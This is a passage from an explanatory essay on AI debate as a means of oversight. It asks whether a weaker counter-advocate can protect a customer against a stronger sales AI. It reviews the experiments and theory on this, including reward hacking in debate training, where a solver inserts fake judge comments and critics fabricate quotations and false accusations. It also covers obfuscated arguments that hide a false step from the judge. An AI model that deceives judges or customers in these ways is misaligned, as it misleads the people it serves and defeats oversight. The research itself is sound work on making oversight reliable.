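When an offer is bad, the judge has a 50% chance of being right if the gap between the advocates (G) equals the truth advantage (T). If the gap is smaller, the judge is right more than half the time. If it is larger, the customer would do better by tossing a coin. The break-even gap is 200 points in this example. It would be about 350 points with the truth advantage implied by the human judges' 88% accuracy.

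Gaps of this size are not extreme. In the example, if each side had the correct answer half the time, the stronger AI would win 70% of all debates at a gap of 200 points and 86% at a gap of 400. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 77% win rate against itself falls between the two, and the tournament's most one-sided match, between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, ended at 86.5%. A seller could therefore pass the break-even point without a new generation of model, perhaps just by generating more drafts.

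### Where the calculation could be wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that the truth advantage does not vary with skill. The tournament showed that it does, and a weak counter-advocate probably gains less from being right than a strong one would. The calculation can allow for this by treating the midpoint between an advocate's two ratings as its overall strength. The break-even gap is then the average of the two advocates' truth advantages. If the seller's AI has a truth advantage of 200 points and the counter-advocate has one of only 50, the break-even gap is 125 points instead of 200. At a gap of 400, the customer would be right about 17% of the time when the seller is wrong, compared with 24% in the simpler version. A very strong seller's AI might have a truth advantage well above 200, though, which would help the customer because the AI would lose more of its strength when defending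 a bad offer.

A seller may also be able to reduce its AI's truth advantage. Developers train chatbots to be honest, and the debaters in these experiments often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the instructions to reduce this, because letting debaters concede could have raised accuracy without showing that judges can recognise the truth. Some of the measured advantage may still come from the models' honesty training, and training a sales AI on successful sales might undo much of that training's effect. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

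Ratings from one kind of judge also don't necessarily apply to another. When language models were the judges, a Claude 2.1 debater was rated 139 points higher than a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater. When people judged debates in which each model argued against a copy of itself, the results for the two models were very similar. A retailer that chose its AI by asking other AIs which was most persuasive might therefore have a smaller advantage with customers than the ratings suggest.

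The truth advantage must also vary by question. A customer can see that a warranty excludes water damage if her counter-advocate quotes the contract. The claim that only 12% of machines break down is much harder to support with a quotation, so the truth may help a lot in the first argument and very little in the second. An average advantage of 200 points across many questions would not protect her on the second kind. The calculation also assumes that she makes no allowance for the seller's AI being stronger.

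The tournament provides little direct evidence about large gaps because it paired debaters of similar rank. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, one side won more than three-quarters of the debates in only four of the 40 matches. The published win rates for individual matches also combine debates in which the stronger side was right with debates in which it was wrong. The 24% is therefore a prediction from fitted ratings, and these results do not test it directly.

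### A gap between the judge and both advocates

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also uses Elo ratings to study games between unequal players. In its debate game, one player, the "Houdini", supplies both debaters. The other, the "Guard", is the judge and wins by choosing the correct answer. The game therefore measures what happens when a judge is less capable than two equal debaters, not when one debater is better than the other.

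The researchers tested language models ranging from a small version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, using 20 questions from each of four collections. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable models were better judges on three of the four collections. A model's rating as a debater barely changed with its general ability, so more capable debaters did not mislead the judge more often.

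This differs from Khan and colleagues' tournament, in which better debaters made the judge more accurate. Engels and colleagues used few questions, which may explain the difference. Both findings are reassuring about matched debates.

Engels and colleagues use the fitted ratings to estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points above the initial judge in general ability. They let the judge work up to the strongest debaters in stages, with each trusted model helping to oversee a slightly stronger one. A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, so debate would add almost nothing. The 51.7% cannot be compared with the 60% in the worked example, because the 400 points here are the gap between the judge and both debaters, measured on a different rating scale.

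It does suggest that equally good advocates are not enough if the user can't follow their arguments. A customer who doesn't understand either AI's account of the warranty terms may do little better than guess, even if her own AI argues as well as the seller's.

A very capable judge needs an opposing advocate less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on programming problems, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger judge was already good at spotting wrong solutions, so the critic had less to add.

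Carro and colleagues also varied the judges and used copies of one model as the debaters. A direct test of the worked example would instead need to put a strong advocate and a weak one before the same judge and record how often the judge is right when the strong advocate is wrong.

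## What have debate experiments measured about stronger and weaker advocates?

Researchers have rarely measured how often a judge is right when one advocate is stronger than the other. Most, like Khan and colleagues, measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model.

Researchers who do pair different debaters mainly want to rank them. They average each debater's results over both sides of every question, which hides how well the judge did. Suppose the stronger advocate wins a share w_T of its debates when it has the true answer and a share w_F when it has the false one. Then

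average win rate = (w_T + w_F) / 2

judge accuracy = (w_T + 1 − w_F) / 2.

A stronger advocate with a win rate of 86% could be winning 97% of debates when it argues for the true answer and 75% when it argues for the false one. The judge would then be right 61% of the time overall and 25% of the time when the stronger advocate argues for the false answer. If the stronger advocate instead wins 86% of debates on either side, the judge would be right 50% of the time overall and 14% of the time when the stronger advocate argues for the false answer.

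### Debates between different models

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring accuracy with unequal advocates. The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The models answered very hard multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one model of the pair was right. The correct model was Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 in about 65% of these cases. Each model then defended its answer for five turns in front of a much weaker AI judge.

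| What the judge received | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, with no exchange between the models | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which either model could change its answer | 62.1% |

A judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with the better model would have been right 64.6% of the time. Judging by the debates was only about as accurate as tossing a coin. Accuracy ranged from 32.6% to 69.2%, depending on the judge, the models and the questions.

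Jiang and colleagues recommend the discussion format, which ended in agreement at least 96% of the time. But they assume that both models are trying to find the truth, which isn't the case when a seller's AI has been instructed to sell a warranty.

The 49.2% average also leaves open the main question of whether the judges were less accurate when the weaker model had the correct answer. They may have been right about half the time whichever model had it, or 65% of the time when the better model had it and 20% when the weaker one did, which would produce almost the same average. The main results don't distinguish these cases. The models also differed in how often they were right, which isn't the same as how persuasive they were.

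In a smaller experiment by Carro and colleagues, 105 people each joined a chat with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. The participants had already read a debate on the question. Their average accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the chat, an increase that could be due to chance. These averages again combine cases where Gemini argued for the true statement with cases where Claude did.

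### What people gain from a second advocate

The main experiments by Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, so they test what a counter-advocate can do against an equally capable opponent. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten subjects, including quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then gave up. The researchers drew on sources such as NASA but did not have experts check the statements.

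Each person chose a statement, read three rounds of argument with up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The five experiments had 507 participants, but the comparison between debate and consultancy included only 172 of them.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
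|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

A lone consultant corrected about as many people as a debate did, but it also talked many more people out of a correct answer. Of the 41 people who were right before a consultancy, 18 changed their minds, compared with 4 of the 38 who were right before a debate. The opposing advocate therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from giving up a correct answer. Similarly, a shopper who already suspects that a warranty is overpriced may need someone to back her up more than new information.

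People also became much more confident after a consultancy, but no more accurate. A customer who talks only to the seller's AI could end up confident in a wrong judgment.

The experiment is too small to establish how much better debate is than consultancy. Final accuracy differed by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15, and the two groups started at different levels.

Combining several people's judgments produced better results. For their analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The members never talked to each other. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave confident people more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. In a separate experiment, letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results. A shopper normally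 decides alone, but a consumer organisation could ask several people to judge the same sales pitch.

Results were mixed when AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading them, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A shopper who lets a small model decide for her could therefore do worse after a debate than if the model had answered without one.

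In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues studied COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people often have strong opinions. They also compared people who started with mainstream beliefs with those who started with sceptical ones. Debate outperformed consultancy, but it improved people's accuracy less than in the work of Carro and colleagues, whose participants began with lower accuracy. AI judges with human-like personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas. Warranties are probably more like unfamiliar subjects, since few shoppers have a firm belief about how often washing machines break down.

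### A lone seller as the extreme case

Consultancy resembles a debate against an infinitely weak opponent, because the judge effectively hears only one case when the opponent's arguments have no effect. Under the rating formula, the chance that a customer rejects a bad offer falls towards zero as the gap between the seller's AI and the customer's grows.

People left alone with a persuader do better than that. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges struggled when the lone consultant had the wrong answer, yet they were right 78% of the time overall. The consultant was wrong in half the cases. Even if the judges believed every consultant who was right, their accuracy x against those who were wrong must satisfy

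0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × x = 78%,

so x is at least 56%. The judges could question the consultant and check its quotes, and they could have guessed many answers anyway.

This conflicts with the formula's prediction for large gaps. Human judges' accuracy in debate implied a truth advantage of about 350 points. With that advantage, the formula gives a customer a 43% chance of rejecting a bad offer when the seller's AI is 400 points stronger than hers. If she would reject 56% of bad offers with no AI arguing against the seller's, the formula predicts that adding the weaker AI would make her decisions worse.

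That could happen. A customer who hears only the seller knows that nobody has presented the other side, but a feeble objection might convince her that there is no good argument against buying. Or the formula may fail for large gaps, because people use their own knowledge and suspicion whatever the advocates say. Existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right. The 56% is also not a general minimum. On the unfamiliar subjects that Carro and colleagues chose, people were right only 48.8% of the time after a consultancy, and the same calculation gives no lower limit.

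A weak counter-advocate might still help by presenting evidence, even if it is bad at answering its opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separated the effect of presenting evidence from the effect of rebuttal, using AI judges and the same kind of reading task. The judge was right 68% of the time after a single consultancy, and 72% when the researchers combined its verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. When the judge read both cases together, it was right about 77% of the time. That was close to the result for debate, although neither consultant had seen the other's arguments.

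In that experiment, most of the benefit came from hearing evidence for both answers. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge didn't learn much from the refutations. Jiang and colleagues' judges even did better with two separate cases than with a debate. For the warranty customer, a counter-advocate that finds and quotes the exclusions may provide most of the benefit, even if the seller's AI would win a long argument about them.

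### When the critic knows no more than the judge

Even a mediocre advocate can inform a judge who can't read the source. Debate has a weaker record when the judge sees everything. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton found that it then offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and could even reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Debate doesn't always help when information is hidden from the judge either, as the GPT-4 debates run by Michael and colleagues had shown in 2023.

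*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, offers an explanation for the mixed results. One AI proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of the same model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the experiment also has a condition in which the judge hears only from the proposer.

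The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. They also reviewed a set of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
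| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other pairings, the two were about equally good at this. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present, and they tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

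If they are right, a counter-advocate that is no better than its user at recognising a bad offer will not help, however fluently it argues. One that is worse could do harm if the user trusts it over her own better judgment. This harm is a guess, because the study did not include a critic that was clearly worse than its judge.

The condition compares the counter-advocate with the user, not with the seller's AI. A free chatbot may be much weaker than the retailer's system and still know more than most customers about warranty exclusions. It probably knows less than the customer about whether she could find $500 for a repair. A user might rely on it for the contract terms and trust her own judgment about her budget. But the proposer and critic were equals in every pairing, so the study doesn't show whether a useful critic would stay useful against a much more persuasive opponent.

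The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, which made its verdict informative. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge largely adopted the critic's opinion. A counter-advocate told to oppose every purchase gives the customer no such signal, because it would object as much to a good warranty at $40 as to a bad one at $200. It might be more useful if it could say that an offer is fair.

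Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a user might not need a counter-advocate that can keep up with the seller's AI in a long exchange.

### Advocates that keep training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model learns when it is rewarded for convincing a judge. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the solutions were right. The model's reward depended on the judge's verdict rather than the answer key, much as a retailer might keep improving its sales AI by rewarding it for each purchase.

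Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic.

The researchers then had the same model play a critic as well, rewarding it more when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the answer key.

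In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A critic alone then protected the judge less well. When the solver could also reply to the critic, the solver's accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. This may explain why extra rounds didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the judges that benefited from a critic could check the solutions themselves. A customer who can't check a claim about the warranty may need to see how each side answers the other.

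The reply was useful partly because the critic had become dishonest. When it faced the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A counter-advocate trained only to win would have the same incentive as a sales AI to mislead the customer.

Two preliminary results from this work bear on unequal advocates. Critics that did not train alongside the solver produced results no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. A ready-made counter-advocate might also lose its value as the retailer's AI learns to get past it. A critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words to restore the balance. A retailer would have to accept such a limit on its own chat window.

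The user's side may not need the best possible critic. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Gould and others (2026) in which adding a critic improved accuracy, but further optimising the critic added little.

### Is a seller's AI handicapped when its claim is false?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an earlier study by Carro and several of the same co-authors, found that models argue better for positions they already hold. If this applies to sales, a retailer's AI should be less convincing when it recommends a warranty it recognises as a bad deal. A weak AI arguing for the customer would then face a less persuasive opponent in the cases where the customer needs help.

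The study shows that models argue less persuasively when they disagree with their assigned position. It doesn't show that they argue less persuasively when the position is false, because it used subjective questions with no correct answer. A mistaken model can agree with a false position. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, every model defended an answer it had reached itself, although one model in each pair was wrong, and the judges did about as well as chance.

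A retailer can also cause its AI to be mistaken by giving it only the brochure and not the repair records, which show that only 12% of the machines need a repair. The AI may then sincerely recommend the warranty, without having to argue against its own assessment.

Training can also weaken the handicap. In one version of the debate training, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded at first, but rarely did by the end of training, because conceding reduced its reward. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so clumsily and sometimes revealed the instruction, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, the solver began giving correct answers instead, which the judge was more likely to accept.

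That result is encouraging for mathematics, where a solver can always look for a better answer. A sales AI can't improve the warranty that the retailer gives it to sell, so training it for sales would more likely make it better at defending a bad warranty.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would have humans judge a debate between two advocates of known, unequal strength, with the stronger one arguing for the false answer. Researchers would first have to measure the advocates' strength with human judges on other questions, because two models can be equally good at convincing people even when AI judges rank them far apart.

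Researchers could use the same model for both advocates, so that they have the same knowledge, and still make one argue better. For example, one advocate could submit its first draft while the other submits the best of 16. Separate versions of the experiment could give one side more words, or information that the other side lacks.

The experiment would need at least five groups of judges:

- One group sees two equal advocates.
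- One sees a strong advocate with the true answer and a weak one with the false answer.
- One sees a strong advocate with the false answer and a weak one with the true answer.
- One hears only the strong advocate, arguing for the false answer.
- One sees the question and no arguments.

Comparing the third and fourth groups matters most to a shopper, because it shows whether a weak counter-advocate is better than none. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 50% accuracy takes about 390 people per group if each person judges one debate. Five groups would need roughly 1,950, about as many as took part in the bookshop experiment.

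Researchers would need to control for speaking order, because it affected verdicts in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that AI judges favoured whoever spoke second. They could do this by having both advocates write at the same time. They could also tell half of the judges which advocate is stronger, to see whether people adjust for this.

Warranties would make good test questions because researchers can use repair records to calculate what a warranty is worth to a buyer who cares only about money. They can then change the price from $200 to $40, so that the seller's AI is right instead of wrong, and keep almost everything else in the debate the same.

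## Can a weaker advocate for the truth still win?

Until someone runs that experiment, most of what we know about very unequal advocates comes from theory. Computer scientists have designed debates that an honest advocate wins even against an opponent with far more computing power. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker can reach the truth by listening to people who would rather mislead her. Both groups make assumptions about what the judge can check, and only some of those assumptions hold for a customer buying a warranty.

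### Finding the one false line

In an invented example, the retailer's AI quotes the customer $1,070 for a washing machine and seven extras. Her own AI advocate adds up the same order from the retailer's published price list and gets $1,040.

| Line | Retailer's AI | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Washing machine | $640 | $640 |
| 2. Delivery | $35 | $35 |
| 3. Installation | $60 | $60 |
| 4. Hose kit | $25 | $25 |
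| 5. Anti-vibration mat | $20 | $20 |
| 6. Removal of the old machine | $75 | $45 |
| 7. Pedestal with drawer | $200 | $200 |
| 8. Recycling fee | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $1,070 | $1,040 |

The customer could check all eight lines herself, but the counter-advocate can save her most of the work by asking three questions:

1. What do lines 1 to 4 add up to? The retailer's AI answers $760. The counter-advocate agrees, so the error must be in lines 5 to 8.
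2. What do lines 5 and 6 add up to? The retailer's AI answers $95. The counter-advocate gets $65, so one of these two lines is wrong.
3. What is line 5? The retailer's AI answers $20, which is right. That leaves line 6.

The customer looks up one price, sees that removal costs $45, and rejects the total.

The retailer's AI can't hide the extra $30 by lying about a subtotal. If it had claimed $790 for the first four lines, so that the other four looked right at $280, the extra $30 would be in the first half and the questions would lead there instead. The parts have to add up to the false total, so at least one part is false at every stage. Each question halves the number of lines left, so ten questions are enough for 1,024 lines and twenty for about a million.

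### How little the honest side needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The theory behind the 2018 debate proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a liar might quickly make up a claim that would take the honest side an impossibly long time to refute. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it would take to do the task without a debate, and the judge needs very little.

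The task is a computation with T steps, each of which a person could check. The rules of the debate must meet two conditions:

- If the claim is true, an honest debater who defends it convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
- If the claim is false, a debater who defends it against an honest opponent convinces the judge with probability at most s.

Here c is above one half and s is below it, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. In the rating formula, this means the truth advantage is larger than any capability gap.

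One of their protocols works like the invoice. A debater states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, the opponent chooses a half to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge has a single step to check. Another protocol adds cross-examination. The judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater, and because the copies cannot confer, a liar has trouble keeping its story consistent. In this version, the debater writes out the whole computation, the opponent names the place where it sees a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

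Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts a contract too long for an expert to read in full. A customer faces the same problem with a warranty's terms and conditions, and the counter-advocate's job would be to point to the clause that matters.

The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it expects three-quarters of people to see a clear flaw in the methods. If the opponent objects, human raters look at only that study, and the AI loses if the share who see a flaw is too far from three-quarters. The guarantee is weaker here, with the honest side winning at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure, but reaching 98% requires about a hundred repetitions.

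The number of human judgements needed is also large, though it does not grow with the task. Even if a small shift in people's judgements changes the final result by no more than the same amount, the published method needs about 20 million samples of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to prove that the number is fixed and did not try to reduce it.

The honest side can be much weaker than its opponent, but it must still be able to do the whole task itself and predict human judgement accurately. A counter-advocate that misreads the price list can't tell which half of the invoice is wrong, so the theorem doesn't help a shopper whose free chatbot makes such mistakes.

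The judge also has to follow the rules. In a real chat, the retailer's AI could reply that the old machine was unusually heavy, and the customer might accept this instead of trusting the price list. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

Computer scientists have long known how to check a single powerful machine's work without an opponent, but their methods require mathematically precise tasks. The main theorems behind these methods fail when the task depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got around this by making two debaters compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead extends the single-machine methods to some tasks that involve human judgement. A retailer's AI could in principle prove its claims this way without a counter-advocate, but only if the retailer agreed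 to follow the protocol.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the invoice example, the counter-advocate can always tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe arguments where it can't. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument, and it has three features:

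- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that checking steps at random is unlikely to find one.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, even though both know that the conclusion is wrong.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a very large number has factors without finding any. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. In the physics debates, they couldn't find a reliable difference between the two.

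The recipe for building such arguments doesn't require the debater to know the truth. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

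A retailer's AI could do something similar with the warranty. Suppose it values the warranty at $260 using 40 assumptions about parts, labour, call-out fees and spoiled laundry, and one of them is badly wrong. The counter-advocate knows from consumer surveys that washing machines rarely need such expensive repairs, but it can't say which assumption is false. If the customer checks one assumption at random, she has a 97.5% chance of finding nothing wrong.

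A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones may also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they contain an error somewhere. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the two sides' probabilities for a final supporting statement were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which is probably unrealistic.

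Obfuscation works even between equally capable AIs, so buying the user a better model doesn't remove the problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by making the debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, so the honest side can go through all of them. That would work for a short invoice, but many arguments would become impractically long.

### Making the other side find the error

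*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep arguments short while protecting the honest side from obfuscation. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives its probability of being correct.
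2. The prover splits the argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims.
4. The prover picks one claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

The prover gains points in a round only if the estimator's probability is wrong in the direction the prover named. A mistake in the last round counts most because the available reward grows each round.

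In the warranty example, the estimator could give each of the 40 assumptions a 2.5% chance of being false. If the retailer's AI doesn't know where the error is, it will probably pick an assumption that is true, and the estimator will be off by only 2.5 percentage points. If the AI splits that assumption into another 40 and again hides an error that neither side can find, the estimator will be off by about 0.06 points. The retailer's AI therefore gains almost nothing from an error it can't locate. The user's side can win by expressing a reasonable amount of doubt, without having to find the mistake as it did in ordinary recursive debate.

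An estimator could abuse this by doubting everything, so an honest prover needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. The paper calls this condition stability. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ (rho) means a sturdier argument. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Then ρ is 4, so a 2.5% doubt about each study creates at most a 10% doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on all 40 of its supporting claims, ρ is 40, and a 2.5% doubt about each could be enough to bring it down.

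The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. If it meets both conditions, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument's breakdown. With two levels, this minimum is 1/64 for the drug argument and 1/64,000 for the chain of 40. A true argument that is too fragile will lose, so the customer would sometimes turn down a good warranty to avoid accepting bad ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

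Prover-estimator debate helps a weak counter-advocate much less than doubly-efficient debate does. The honest estimator needs computation comparable to its opponent's, and in the proof it gets this by repeatedly consulting a model as capable as the prover. The upper bound on this consulting is proportional to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, so going from two claims to ten multiplies the bound by about 84 million.

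Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the correct answers, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that training produces something similar. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it may not hold for an individual customer's question.

### Evidence a seller can hide but not forge

Economists usually ignore computing power and ask what each side will choose to disclose. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that the parties have verifiable information, so a retailer in such a model can withhold its repair records but can't fake them.

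They find that a decision-maker may not need competing advocates if she is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' motives, and reasons well about their behaviour. If a covered repair costs $500, a $200 warranty breaks even when 40% of machines need repair. A retailer whose records showed a 60% failure rate would want customers to see them. Customers would then grow suspicious of retailers that showed nothing, so a retailer with a 50% rate would publish its records too, and so on down to 40%. A customer who follows this reasoning can treat missing records as a sign that the warranty is a bad deal.

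Many customers will not reason this way and may believe what they see. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties is generally not enough to inform such customers. For example, two retailers that sell overpriced warranties would both want to hide the failure rate. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the customer's need for knowledge and suspicion. A counter-advocate with records showing a 12% failure rate would produce them if the retailer's AI did not. It could write much worse than the retailer's AI and still win, because the records would settle the matter.

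But the counter-advocate must have that document. Gentzkow and Kamenica also find that more competition tends to bring out more information, but in their model nobody starts with private information and investigating is free. Neither condition holds for a retailer with its own repair records.

### Who has to prove it?

A customer could also look into the warranty herself instead of listening to two advocates. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares these approaches for an arbitrator settling a dispute. Shin finds that hearing the two parties' cases is strictly better than investigating, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

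A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all warranty offers are good. The retailer's AI can prove that a good offer is good 90% of the time, and the counter-advocate can prove that a bad offer is bad 20% of the time. Neither can fake a proof. The cases with no proof are then

good offers: 50% × 10% = 5% of all offers

bad offers: 50% × 80% = 40% of all offers.

When neither side proves its case, the offer is bad about 89% of the time. A customer who refuses every unproven offer will be right 95% of the time, because she errs only on the 5% of offers that are good but unproven. If she accepts every offer that the counter-advocate can't disprove, she will be right 60% of the time. If she investigated by herself, with a 55% chance of finding proof (the average of the two sides' chances), and guessed when she found nothing, she would be right 77.5% of the time.

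The retailer's better access to proof helps the customer here, because she can learn more from its failure to offer any. If both sides had a 55% chance of finding proof, refusing unproven offers would make her right 77.5% of the time, which is no better than investigating herself. An information gap is therefore less dangerous if she knows it exists and requires the better-informed side to prove its claims.

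The counter-advocate's own evidence adds nothing to the 95%. A customer who refuses every unproven offer would do equally well if her AI never found any proof, or if it found proof 50% of the time instead of 20%. Shin likewise finds increasing returns to improving a party's information, so a small improvement to a poorly informed advocate may help little. Even a weak counter-advocate could tell the customer to buy nothing until the retailer shows its repair records.

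### Getting both sides to search

So far, the advocates have either had evidence or lacked it, but in practice someone has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two advocates can be better than hiring one neutral investigator. The paper assumes that searching takes effort that the employer can't observe, and that the investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision.

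Under these assumptions, a neutral investigator has a reason to stop early. Suppose she earns a bonus if her findings change the decision, and she has found a good reason to decline the warranty. If she keeps looking and finds an equally good reason to buy it, the two cancel out and she loses her bonus. If two advocates are each paid when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search. Each will hide evidence that hurts its case, but the other has a reason to look for that evidence. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that reward the information itself, and also finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

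The result is less reassuring when one side can search much more than the other. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a neutral investigator, who averages the evidence, with a contest that depends on each party's most favourable piece of evidence. It finds that neither is always better. To see how unequal searching could mislead a judge, imagine customer ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a true average of 50. The retailer's AI presents the highest rating it finds, the counter-advocate presents the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. If each side looks through nine ratings, they will typically present 90 and 10, and the judge arrives at 50. If the retailer's AI looks through 99 ratings and the counter-advocate through four, they will typically present 99 and 20, and the judge arrives at 59.5, which is too high even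 though both ratings are genuine.

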